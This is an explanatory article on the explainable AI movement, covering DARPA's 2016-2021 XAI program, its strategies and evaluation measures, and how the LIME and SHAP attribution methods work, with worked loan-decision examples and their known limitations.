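# The explainable AI movement and DARPA's XAI program, 2016 to 2021

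## What is explainable AI, and why did it become a research goal in 2016?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on AI systems that give users understandable reasons for their outputs. It deals mainly with machine learning, in which a system learns its behavior from data and no programmer writes down the reasons for a particular result. The idea is much older than 2016, but XAI grew into a movement after August of that year, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a four-year program under that name. By then, engineers were struggling to debug their own systems, and people affected by automated decisions had begun to ask for the reasons behind them.

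### Trained models, trees and networks

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers that show each one's income, debts, missed payments, years in the same job, and whether they repaid. A programmer could write lending rules by hand. With machine learning, the programmer instead chooses a type of formula with many adjustable numbers (parameters) and runs a procedure that adjusts them until the formula's outputs match the old records as closely as possible. The result is a trained model. Given a new applicant's details, it estimates, say, a 31 percent chance of default, and the bank turns the applicant down.

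The simplest models to read are decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no tests. A tree for loan decisions might test whether an applicant owes more than 40 percent of a year's income and, if so, whether the applicant has missed a payment in the last two years. If both answers are yes, it declines the loan. Training picks the tests and the cut-off points, but a small finished tree fits on a sheet of paper, and a loan officer can trace the path from the top to the refusal.

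A neural network does the same job with layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies some simple rule to the sum, for example replacing any negative total with zero:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

In the first layer, the $x$'s are the applicant's figures, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer passes its outputs to the next, and the last layer produces the prediction. A "deep" network is one with many layers. Even a small network for the bank, with 20 facts about each applicant, two layers of 100 units and a single output, has 12,301 parameters. Seeing them all would not help the applicant understand the decision, because no single parameter can be read as a statement about loans. Each of the 100 units in the first layer combines the debt figure with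 the 19 other figures. The effect of debt on the result also varies from person to person, because a unit that contributes nothing for one applicant may contribute a lot for another.

This can matter even when a network performs well. Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, an October 2016 Nature feature reprinted in Scientific American, describes an early example. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a network to steer a Humvee by imitating his driving. It drove well until it approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. There was no line of code he could check for the cause. He had to run many different images through the software to work out that the network had been using the roadside grass to find the direction of the road, and that the bridge had disrupted this.

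### Black boxes, and two ways of dealing with them

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot readily follow. Discussions of the subject often confuse two reasons for this. The owner may keep the formula secret, or people may be unable to understand the formula even when they can inspect it. A court order to disclose the formula would end the secrecy but do very little to make the model understandable.

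One solution is to use an interpretable model, meaning one simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly, such as the short tree above. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) defines such models as ones that need no additional method to explain them, but notes that the structure may still be too complex for a particular person. Nearly everyone can follow a tree with five tests, but nobody can follow one with five thousand. Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the reader as well as the model.

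The other way is to keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The bank could feed the refused application through the network again with lower and lower debts until the prediction changes, then write to the applicant that debts were the main obstacle. This lets the bank keep whatever accuracy the network gives it, but the explanation is based only on the network's inputs and outputs, so it may be wrong. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility for how convincing people find it. The applicant sees only the letter, so they can judge its plausibility but not its faithfulness.

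Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for example that an application failed mostly because of the applicant's debts. A global explanation accounts for the model's behavior as a whole, for example that debts count most across all applicants, and years in the same job count only for people on low incomes. A small decision tree gives the bank both, since the path to the refusal is a local explanation and the whole tree is a global one. For a neural network, the bank generally needs a different method for each. An applicant mainly wants the local explanation, but a regulator looking for discrimination needs the global one, because each refusal letter can look reasonable even when the refusals together form an unfair pattern.

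Writers use these words differently, and some treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. Schwalbe and Finzel had to reconcile the vocabulary of more than 50 earlier surveys.

### From printed rules to the abbreviation XAI

Researchers first got computers to explain their reasoning by having them print the rules they used. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections by chaining together if-then rules collected from experts. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see, in English, the rule that needed the answer. Typing HOW showed the steps behind an earlier conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, says that for a program of this kind, explaining can simply mean printing the rules. Schwalbe and Finzel trace the abbreviation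 XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. It described Full Spectrum Command, a game for training US Army officers in which the player commanded about 120 computer-controlled soldiers. In the review after a mission, the player could click on any soldier and choose from five fixed questions, such as what the platoon's mission was or how much ammunition it had left. The program could report that a platoon had to secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it, but it could not explain why, because its programmers had encoded the order of the steps without the reason for it.

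MYCIN's limits were similar. One of its rules linked living in California's San Joaquin Valley to fungal infection, but the program didn't represent how living there led to infection. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for DARPA's program, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) describe how researchers in the 1980s came to realize that reciting a program's steps often failed to tell users what they wanted to know. Rule-based expert systems then fell from favor, and interest in explaining them declined too, in what Mueller and colleagues call an "Explainability Winter" that lasted from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. When research picked up again in the mid-2010s, the problem was harder than it had been for MYCIN, because a trained network doesn't contain rules dictated by experts that can be translated back into English fairly easily.

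### What happened between 2012 and 2016

The technical cause was the success of deep learning. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto won a photograph classification contest by a wide margin. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the team's network, which had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million images. On test images from the contest's 2010 edition, the network's five best guesses out of 1,000 labels missed the right one 17 percent of the time, considerably better than the previous best. Companies were soon using deep learning in self-driving cars and product recommendations.

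The methods that performed best on images were also among the hardest to understand, and some of their mistakes were strange. In 2014 a team led by Jeff Clune at the University of Wyoming found that networks labeled a pattern of black and yellow stripes as a school bus, and that networks with different training data made the same mistakes. Zoubin Ghahramani of the University of Cambridge told Castelvecchi that in many countries a bank that denies a loan is legally required to explain why, which a deep-learning algorithm might be unable to do.

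Some researchers thought the worry was overblown. Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, argued in Scientific American that people trust their own brains all the time with no idea how they work. Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician at the École Polytechnique in Paris, observed that doctors give reasons for a diagnosis but need twenty years to become good, because much of what they know is not in books. They had a point, since a human expert's stated reasons can also be a poor guide to how the expert reached the answer. But the argument is weaker where someone has to answer for the result. Decades earlier, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by MYCIN's developers, had argued that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice and so need to understand it. In the group's survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important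 requirement for a computer consultant.

In January 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind announced that AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, had beaten the European champion five games to none. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one, as Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* reported. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a running account of the match, records that several of the program's moves in the second game surprised the expert commentators. Even before the match, a Nature editorial quoted in the magazine Reason had warned that "a human can hardly check its working". The editorial contrasted this with the conventional software that tells an engineer where to put a rivet in an aircraft wing, whose assumptions the engineer can examine.

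AlphaGo is a slightly odd argument for explanations, because anyone could tell from the results that it played well without knowing its reasons. A loan refusal is harder to check, since the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. AlphaGo probably made the problem vivid to people outside the field by outplaying experts in ways its own makers could not explain.

Press reporting drew attention to the other kind of opacity, commercial secrecy. In May 2016 the investigative news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a widely used score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and reported that the company behind it did not publicly disclose how it calculated the scores. Advances in explaining neural networks would not remove this obstacle.

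In April 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts certain fully automated decisions about people and whose rules took effect in May 2018. People soon disagreed about whether it gives anyone a right to an explanation, but Schwalbe and Finzel credit the law with pushing researchers and companies to put more weight on accountability. Their survey, citing an earlier one, attributes the popularity of the term XAI to DARPA. Mueller and colleagues cite work on visualizing deep networks from 2014 and earlier, so demand for explainable AI seems to have existed before DARPA popularized the term and funded the research.

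### Three groups with different questions

Machine-learning researchers mostly wanted to understand and repair their own systems. Mueller and colleagues found many papers on visualizing and comparing deep networks, written for other researchers. Andrea Vedaldi's group at the University of Oxford, for instance, ran a trained network's computations in reverse to reconstruct the images behind them and see which features the network represented. The bank's engineer wants to know whether the model relies on some accident of the old records, as Pomerleau's network relied on grass. An explanation for that purpose can be technical and incomplete, provided it is faithful.

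Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and in the related field of human factors focused on the user. They wanted an explanation to improve the user's mental model, or picture of how the system works. Evaluators can test this mental model by asking the user to predict what the system will do next. Mueller and colleagues, several of whom came from this tradition, urged evaluators to measure how well the person and machine perform together, since an accurate explanation can still leave the user no better at the task. For them, the important person at the bank is the loan officer, who has to know when to overrule the model. A loan officer may also want to ask follow-up questions, so these researchers tended to treat explanation as a dialogue.

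Lawyers wanted reasons that someone could check against a rule. Mueller and colleagues take their account of the social issues from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who separated four complaints about an algorithm: that it is secret, that it is too complex for a layperson, that its decisions are unreasonable even though they use rationally justifiable information, and that its decisions are unjust. Better explanation techniques mainly help with complexity. Someone refused a loan may understand exactly how the model reached its decision and still object that the law forbids refusing a loan on those grounds. This applicant needs a justification, an argument that the decision was right or lawful, which a description of the computation does not supply.

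Mueller and colleagues warned against confusing justification with explanation. A justification can persuade a user without conveying anything about a system's strengths and limits. Their example is the assurance that a medical program draws on the best physicians in the country. They also worried that a diagram that satisfies a computer scientist could be mistaken for an explanation that would help a loan officer.

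## What did DARPA ask researchers to build?

DARPA designed its program for people who, like the loan officer, have to act on a system's output but did not build the system. It published its call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on August 10, 2016. DARPA asked for new or modified machine-learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, so a good explanation should sometimes make a user trust the system less.

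DARPA attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems partly to AI's success. Programs like MYCIN were easier to explain than the machine-learning systems that replaced them, but they cost too much to build and worked poorly in complicated real-world conditions. DARPA expected the newer systems' opacity to limit their usefulness, particularly to the Department of Defense, which was likely to use a growing number of autonomous systems. DARPA asked for "revolutionary advances" and ruled out proposals that would mainly refine existing practice.

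### The end user and the six questions

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who gets recommendations from software that searches large amounts of data and must decide which to investigate. The other was a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides how to use it on future missions. In its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (August 26, 2016), DARPA specified that the user would be an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. Explanations did not have to adapt to how much a particular user knew.

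David Gunning, the program's manager, described an analyst in an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019). Algorithms flagged items for her to review, but she had to put her name on any recommendation that went forward and would take the blame for a mistake. Gunning was glad the program had left out tools for developers, since plenty of other people were building those.

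The day after the announcement, Gunning presented the plan to prospective bidders. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed six questions a user might ask an AI system. The first two were "Why did you do that?" and why the system had not done something different. The next three were when it works well, when it goes wrong, and when the user should rely on it. The last was "How do I correct an error?"

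Suppose software labels a video clip as two trucks being loaded, an example close to one on Gunning's slides. An analyst might want to know what in the clip led to that label and why the software did not choose "parked trucks" instead. Local explanations of that one label can answer both questions. She might also want to know whether the software tends to make mistakes at night. For that she needs a more global account of its strengths and weaknesses, which should also help her judge when to trust it.

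DARPA promised least on correcting errors. Gunning's slides also listed what users of a finished system would be able to say, with "How do I correct an error?" replaced by the weaker "I know why you erred". In the announcement, DARPA wrote only that explanations might "perhaps" help users correct mistakes, and conceded that correction was beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time.

### Three strategies

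DARPA suggested three strategies, which bidders could combine or replace with something else.

Deep explanation means changing a deep network, or adding to it, so that it learns features people can recognize or generates explanations itself. One of DARPA's examples was training a second network to write the explanation, as Hendricks and colleagues had done for images earlier in 2016. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning 2017), an update on the program, includes a sample explanation that identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. DARPA pointed out that a second network could do this without anyone working out which features the original network used. This makes the explanation's faithfulness doubtful, because the sentence could describe a woodpecker well even if the original network had relied on the tree trunk behind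 the bird.

The second strategy, interpretable models, replaces the network with a learning method that produces a model people can read. DARPA cited Bayesian Rule Lists, which Letham, Rudin and colleagues had used to predict strokes. The method learns an ordered list of if-then rules, each with a probability. A list for the bank might say that an applicant who has missed a payment in the last year has a 40 percent chance of default. Any other applicant whose debts exceed 40 percent of annual income has a 25 percent chance, and everyone else has a 5 percent chance. The loan officer reads down the list until a rule fits. Since the list is the model, there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe it. DARPA wanted work of this kind even if the models' performance was "less than optimal". It also mentioned methods that learn richer models, such as models of cause and effect.

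Model induction means experimenting on a trained model as a black box to infer a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way. DARPA's example was the method now known as LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had published in 2016. The approach is attractive because it should work for almost any machine-learning system, including existing ones. DARPA also suggested that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This was an odd suggestion, because people who rationalize a decision usually make up a respectable reason for it afterward.

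### A chart of accuracy against explainability

Gunning also showed the bidders a chart with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning was at the accurate but opaque end, decision trees were at the explainable but less accurate end, and methods such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, were in between. The program aimed to avoid this trade-off by producing more explainable models "while maintaining a high level of learning performance".

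He labeled the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrated an idea rather than plotting measurements. It could hardly have plotted them, since a method's accuracy depends on the task. A decision tree might do about as well as a network on the bank's 20 facts about each applicant and much worse on photographs. DARPA's announcement called the tension between accuracy and explainability "inherent", but then said only that the most accurate methods are "often" the least explainable. Three years later, Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. They reprinted the chart and called it notional in the text but not in the caption, so someone who saw only the picture could easily have taken it for data.

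DARPA planned to fund a variety of methods so that future developers could choose how much accuracy to give up for explainability.

### Two test problems and twelve teams

DARPA asked bidders to work on one or both of two problems. The first, data analytics, came from intelligence work. Algorithms that flag items for analysts often raise false alarms, and they can drift, becoming less accurate as the world comes to differ from the training data. DARPA preferred test problems that combined video with other kinds of data and needed explanations not obvious from the video alone.

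The autonomy problem involved reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In Gunning's example, a simulated drone would explain its behavior after a mission, and the operator would then decide which tasks to give it next time. DARPA cited the paper on the 2004 Army training game, which had explained its soldiers' behavior in much the same setting. DARPA was much more interested in explanations of higher-level decisions that matter to the operator than in how the system controls its motors. It kept the whole program unclassified and told bidders that their own first test problems did not have to concern defense.

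Each developer team had to deliver a complete system with both an explainable model and an explanation interface, meaning the visual displays, text or dialogue that present the explanation to the user. Gunning therefore wanted a machine-learning group and a human-computer interaction group on every team, and DARPA told bidders that it would weight the two components equally. A separate psychology team would summarize existing theories of explanation for the developers, then turn those theories into a computational model (software that predicts how effective a given explanation will be). This was ambitious, and in Gunning and Aha's 2019 schedule the team's first-phase task had become a "theoretical model".

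DARPA chose 11 developer teams. Three worked on both autonomy and data analytics, three on autonomy only, and five on data analytics only. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team, which produced the literature review by Mueller and colleagues. DARPA gave the job of evaluator to the Naval Research Laboratory without inviting bids.

Work began in May 2017 and was to last four years. For the first 18 months, the teams would test their systems on problems of their own choosing. For the remaining 30 months, they would all work on common problems set by the evaluator, because DARPA could not tell which method explained best if 11 teams used different tasks and different users. In early 2019 Gunning told TechTalks that he still expected to consolidate the test problems into four or five. But later that year Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator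 would both select the problems for the second phase, which suggests that DARPA had loosened the plan.

At the end of the program, the teams were to deliver a library of software modules that others could develop further for military or commercial use, according to DARPA's program page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

### How DARPA planned to measure explanations

DARPA acknowledged that measuring how well an explanation works was itself a research problem. In his slides for bidders, Gunning proposed five measures and marked the last one "Extra Credit".

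| Measure | What the evaluator would look for |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and how useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions and the model as a whole, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do and how to intervene |
| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves users' decisions, with some artificial tasks added to find out what they have understood |
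| Trust assessment | Whether users go on to trust and use the system appropriately |
| Correctability (extra credit) | Whether users can identify and correct errors, including by further training |

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to collect, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a system recommends 100 items to an analyst, and 80 of them are worth pursuing. If the explanations help her reject 15 of the 20 bad items and none of the good ones, she is right 95 times. If the explanations are merely persuasive, she may accept all 100 and rate the system highly, even though she is right only 80 times. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and it can be detected by measures of task performance and trust but not by satisfaction ratings.

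DARPA's list did not include faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation gives the system's real reasons for a decision. The mental-model tests could measure it indirectly, because a user who has learned a false account of the system should do worse at predicting its behavior. But that works only if the evaluator picks the right test cases. Someone who believes that the bird network relies on a red spot, when it really relies on tree trunks, will predict its answers correctly until a photograph shows a woodpecker on a lawn. DARPA also told bidders that an explanation did not have to persuade the user that it was correct, and only had to provide "an understandable rationale for the machine's decision". This was a sensible guard against explanations designed to win users over, but it didn't give the teams a way to check that the rationale was the real one.

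In the announcement, DARPA described automated tests that developers could run at any time, quick studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small tasks for pay) perhaps every month, and more demanding experiments with people every year. Gunning and Aha later described four conditions for these experiments. Users would do a task with the new system giving full, partial, or no explanations, or with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. Comparing the new system with and without explanations shows how they affect the user. The comparison with the state-of-the-art system is also necessary because a team might have made its model more explainable but worse, and users might then have been better off with the opaque one.

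DARPA had named domain experts as its target, but the first experiments did not use them. Gunning told TechTalks that most of the subjects were Mechanical Turk workers or "college sophomores", and that the teams had mostly designed tasks that needed little specialist knowledge. He planned to move toward realistic military problems and military personnel later. That is a reasonable way to begin, but a student who has just learned a task may use explanations differently from an analyst with years of experience and a reputation to protect.

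The list of measures also changed. Gunning and Aha's 2019 list included a new category, "explanation goodness", for rating an explanation's features against set criteria. It omitted correctability, although that measure remained in the original diagram, which they reprinted.

### Why "explainable"?

DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website for the program's software toolkit. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2017), a budget document for research, development, test and evaluation, gives the program's earlier name as "Understanding Machine Intelligence".

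Gunning and Aha wrote that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make AI systems easier for people to understand through effective explanations. The name also reflected an interest in the psychology of explanation. Publishing the parameters of the bank's network would make it transparent but no easier to understand. An explanation works only if a particular person understands it, so researchers working on explainable AI have to study people as well as models. "Interpretable AI" would also have been a confusing name because interpretable models were only one of the program's three strategies.

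### The money

DARPA's announcement did not fix the size of the awards, but Gunning told bidders to expect about 8 to 12 developer teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. That implies a total of $6.4 million to $24 million a year, plus the cost of the psychology team. Individual contracts were toward the upper end. The company Charles River Analytics, which led a team with Brown University and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, or about $2 million a year. Oregon State University's award was $6.5 million.

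DARPA requested $23.8 million for the program in fiscal 2018 and $22.0 million in 2019, but its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists the actual figures as $17.4 million and $18.8 million. It also contains a request for $26.1 million for 2020. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for fiscal 2017, when the teams had only just started. If Congress granted the 2020 request in full, the total for the four years was about $73 million, and the program still had several months to run in fiscal 2021.

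In these budget documents DARPA justified the program a little differently, arguing that developers, users and senior leaders would have to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" AI systems, so the systems had to explain themselves in a way that military users could understand and trust. Confidence is a less demanding goal than appropriate trust, since people can feel confident in a system that does not deserve it. DARPA had a separate program, Assured Autonomy, for guaranteeing that learning systems would operate safely, and in 2018 it described that program as an outgrowth of XAI.

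## How do LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction?

LIME, which DARPA used as its example of model induction, and SHAP, published in 2017, became the standard tools for that strategy. Both explain a single prediction with a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed. A bank could apply either method to the network it used to refuse the loan, then cite the applicant's debts and missed payments as the main reasons in its letter.

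The two methods define "contributed" differently, and both need shortcuts to compute it. Most of the criticism concerns either the definitions or the shortcuts.

### LIME's simple model of a small neighborhood

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, where "model-agnostic" means that it works on any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still behave simply near one input, much as a winding road looks straight over a few meters. LIME therefore fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and requires it to be accurate only near that input.

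For the refused applicant, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Rewrite the application as a row of switches, one for each fact about the applicant, all set to "on".
2. Make several thousand altered applications by turning random switches off. Where a fact is off, fill in a substitute value, for example one drawn from the bank's other applicants.
3. Run every altered application through the network and record the predicted chance of default.
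4. Give each altered application a weight according to how close it is to the real one.
5. Fit a linear model that uses only a few facts to these weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

For text, turning a switch off means deleting a word. For a photograph, it means graying out a patch of similar neighboring pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

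Here $x$ is the application, $f$ is the network, and $g$ is a simple model from the set $G$ that LIME may choose from. $\pi_x$ measures closeness to $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The symbol $\arg\min$ selects the $g$ with the smallest total, and this $g$ is the explanation, $\xi(x)$. A more complicated $g$ could imitate the network better but would be harder to read, so the formula balances the two.

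In the version they tested, $g$ is linear and $\mathcal{L}$ is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z$ is an altered application, $z'$ is its row of switches, and $D$ is the distance between $z$ and the original. The width $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighborhood. An altered application at distance $\sigma$ gets 37 percent of the weight of an exact copy of the original, and one at twice that distance gets less than 2 percent. $\Omega$ caps the number of features, for example at six or ten words.

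With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also described two limits of the method. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", graying out patches cannot show why, because the tint covers the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear $g$ will be faithful.

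### Wolves, huskies and snow

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions that used at most ten words to judge whether a product review was positive. Because they knew which words the models used, they could check how many LIME recovered. It found more than 90 percent on average. This is good evidence, although models that simple can mostly be understood without LIME.

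LIME can also expose a model that scores well in testing but performs poorly on new data. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94 percent of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of religious and atheist web pages, the classifier was right only 57 percent of the time.

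The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call anything on snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to graduate students who had taken at least one graduate machine learning course, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered the same questions again.

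| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a likely feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The result became a favorite illustration of explainable AI, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The sample of 27 people was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged, and there was no control group that saw the pictures a second time without explanations. More importantly, the experiment tested only a bad classifier. Appropriate trust also means continuing to rely on a good model, and an explanation that made people suspicious of every model would have done just as well in this test.

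### How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows its definition of a contribution from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The score of feature $i$ is

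$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any set of features that excludes $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the values of the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in that average when the value of $i$ also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The formula averages the change in output when $i$ is revealed over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

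Suppose the bank's network uses just two facts about an applicant, who has large debts (A) and owns a home (B).

| What the model knows | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.30 |
| A, large debts | 0.50 |
| B, home ownership | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

If A comes first, it raises the estimate by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50, and B then adds 0.10. If B comes first, it lowers the estimate by 0.10, and A then adds 0.40. The average change is 0.30 for A and 0 for B. These scores add up, as they must, to the 0.30 difference between this applicant's estimate and the starting estimate. But B scores 0 even though it changes the estimate by 0.10 in either order.

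This happens because the two facts interact. Home ownership is a good sign on its own but a bad sign in someone with large debts. Separately, the facts change the starting estimate by +0.20 and −0.10, which would give 0.40, but the model's output is 0.60. SHAP splits the extra 0.20 equally, so A gets 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and B gets −0.10 + 0.10 = 0. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the model ignores a feature, or that it uses the feature in ways that cancel out.

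The difference could matter to the applicant. If the bank refuses anyone above 0.55, it refuses this applicant at 0.60. The 0.50 for large debts alone is an average over owners and non-owners, so someone with the same debts and no home would score below 0.50 and get the loan. A letter based on SHAP would say that home ownership played no part. LIME's linear surrogate has a similar limitation, since it also gives each feature a single number. Lundberg, Erion and Lee addressed this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) with SHAP interaction values, which report joint effects separately. In the example they would show −0.10 for home ownership by itself and 0.20 for the combination. The drawback is that the explanation becomes a table of pairs instead of a short list, with 190 pairs for 20 facts.

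### Why Shapley values looked like the right answer

Lundberg and Lee gave a mathematical argument for preferring SHAP. They considered every method that explains a prediction as a starting value plus one score per feature, a class that includes LIME, and asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
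- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not go down.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME, whose weights Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen by judgment, must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency in some cases.

The theorem is correct, but it only determines how to divide the winnings once $v$ is given, not what $v$ should be. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) also questioned additivity, one of the classic axioms behind the result, which requires that the scores for the sum of two games equal the sum of their separate scores. They quoted a game theory textbook's remark that this axiom is "not nearly so innocent as the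 other two".

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgment. They asked people to divide the credit for a sickness score of 2, where the score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP, which gives each symptom +1, than with LIME. Yet if a patient with both symptoms recovers from the cough, the score rises from 2 to 5, whereas "+1 for cough" naturally suggests that it would fall. The agreement is evidence that people find SHAP's explanation plausible, but in this case the plausible explanation is a poor guide to the model.

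### Missing features and faster versions

The formula requires the model's output when only some of the features are known, but a network built for 20 inputs cannot run on 12. Lundberg and Lee define the missing output as a conditional average, which for the bank means the average prediction over applicants who share the known facts. Few past applicants will match on 12 facts, so SHAP usually keeps the known facts and fills in the rest from randomly chosen rows of a background dataset, as though the features were independent. A cruder approximation fills in each missing feature's average value, which is correct only if the features are independent and the model is linear.

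The other obstacle is the number of feature combinations. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and averaging the network's output for each subset over 100 background applicants would take about 105 million runs for a single letter.

KernelSHAP reduces this by estimating all the scores at once from a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's weighted regression yields Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and uses the weights

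$$\pi_{x}(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is the number switched on. With 20 features, a sample with one feature on has a weight of 0.05, and so does a sample with 19 on, while a sample with ten on has a weight of about one millionth. LIME would count the sample with 19 facts far more than the sample with one, because it is closer to the real application. So although both methods explain a single prediction, SHAP is not really describing the model's behavior near the applicant. It describes how the prediction got from the average to this applicant's result.

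TreeSHAP, from the 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, is faster still but works only on models built from decision trees, such as random forests and gradient boosting machines, which combine many trees. It uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values exactly, without sampling. It can estimate the conditional averages by counting how many training cases end up in each branch, so it need not assume that features are independent.

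### Explanations that change between runs

LIME alters inputs at random, so a second run can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". Later researchers mostly disagreed, and *Green LIME* (2025) describes instability as the most frequent criticism of the method. A developer can make the results repeatable by fixing the seed of the random number generator, but the explanation still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed.

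The neighborhood width $\sigma$ can also cause problems. If it is too small, a few nearby samples determine the explanation, and if it is too large, the explanation is no longer local. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the right width is especially hard to find when there are many features. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues, groups the problems under locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and warns that fixing one can worsen another. For instance, taking more samples makes the explanation more stable but slower to compute.

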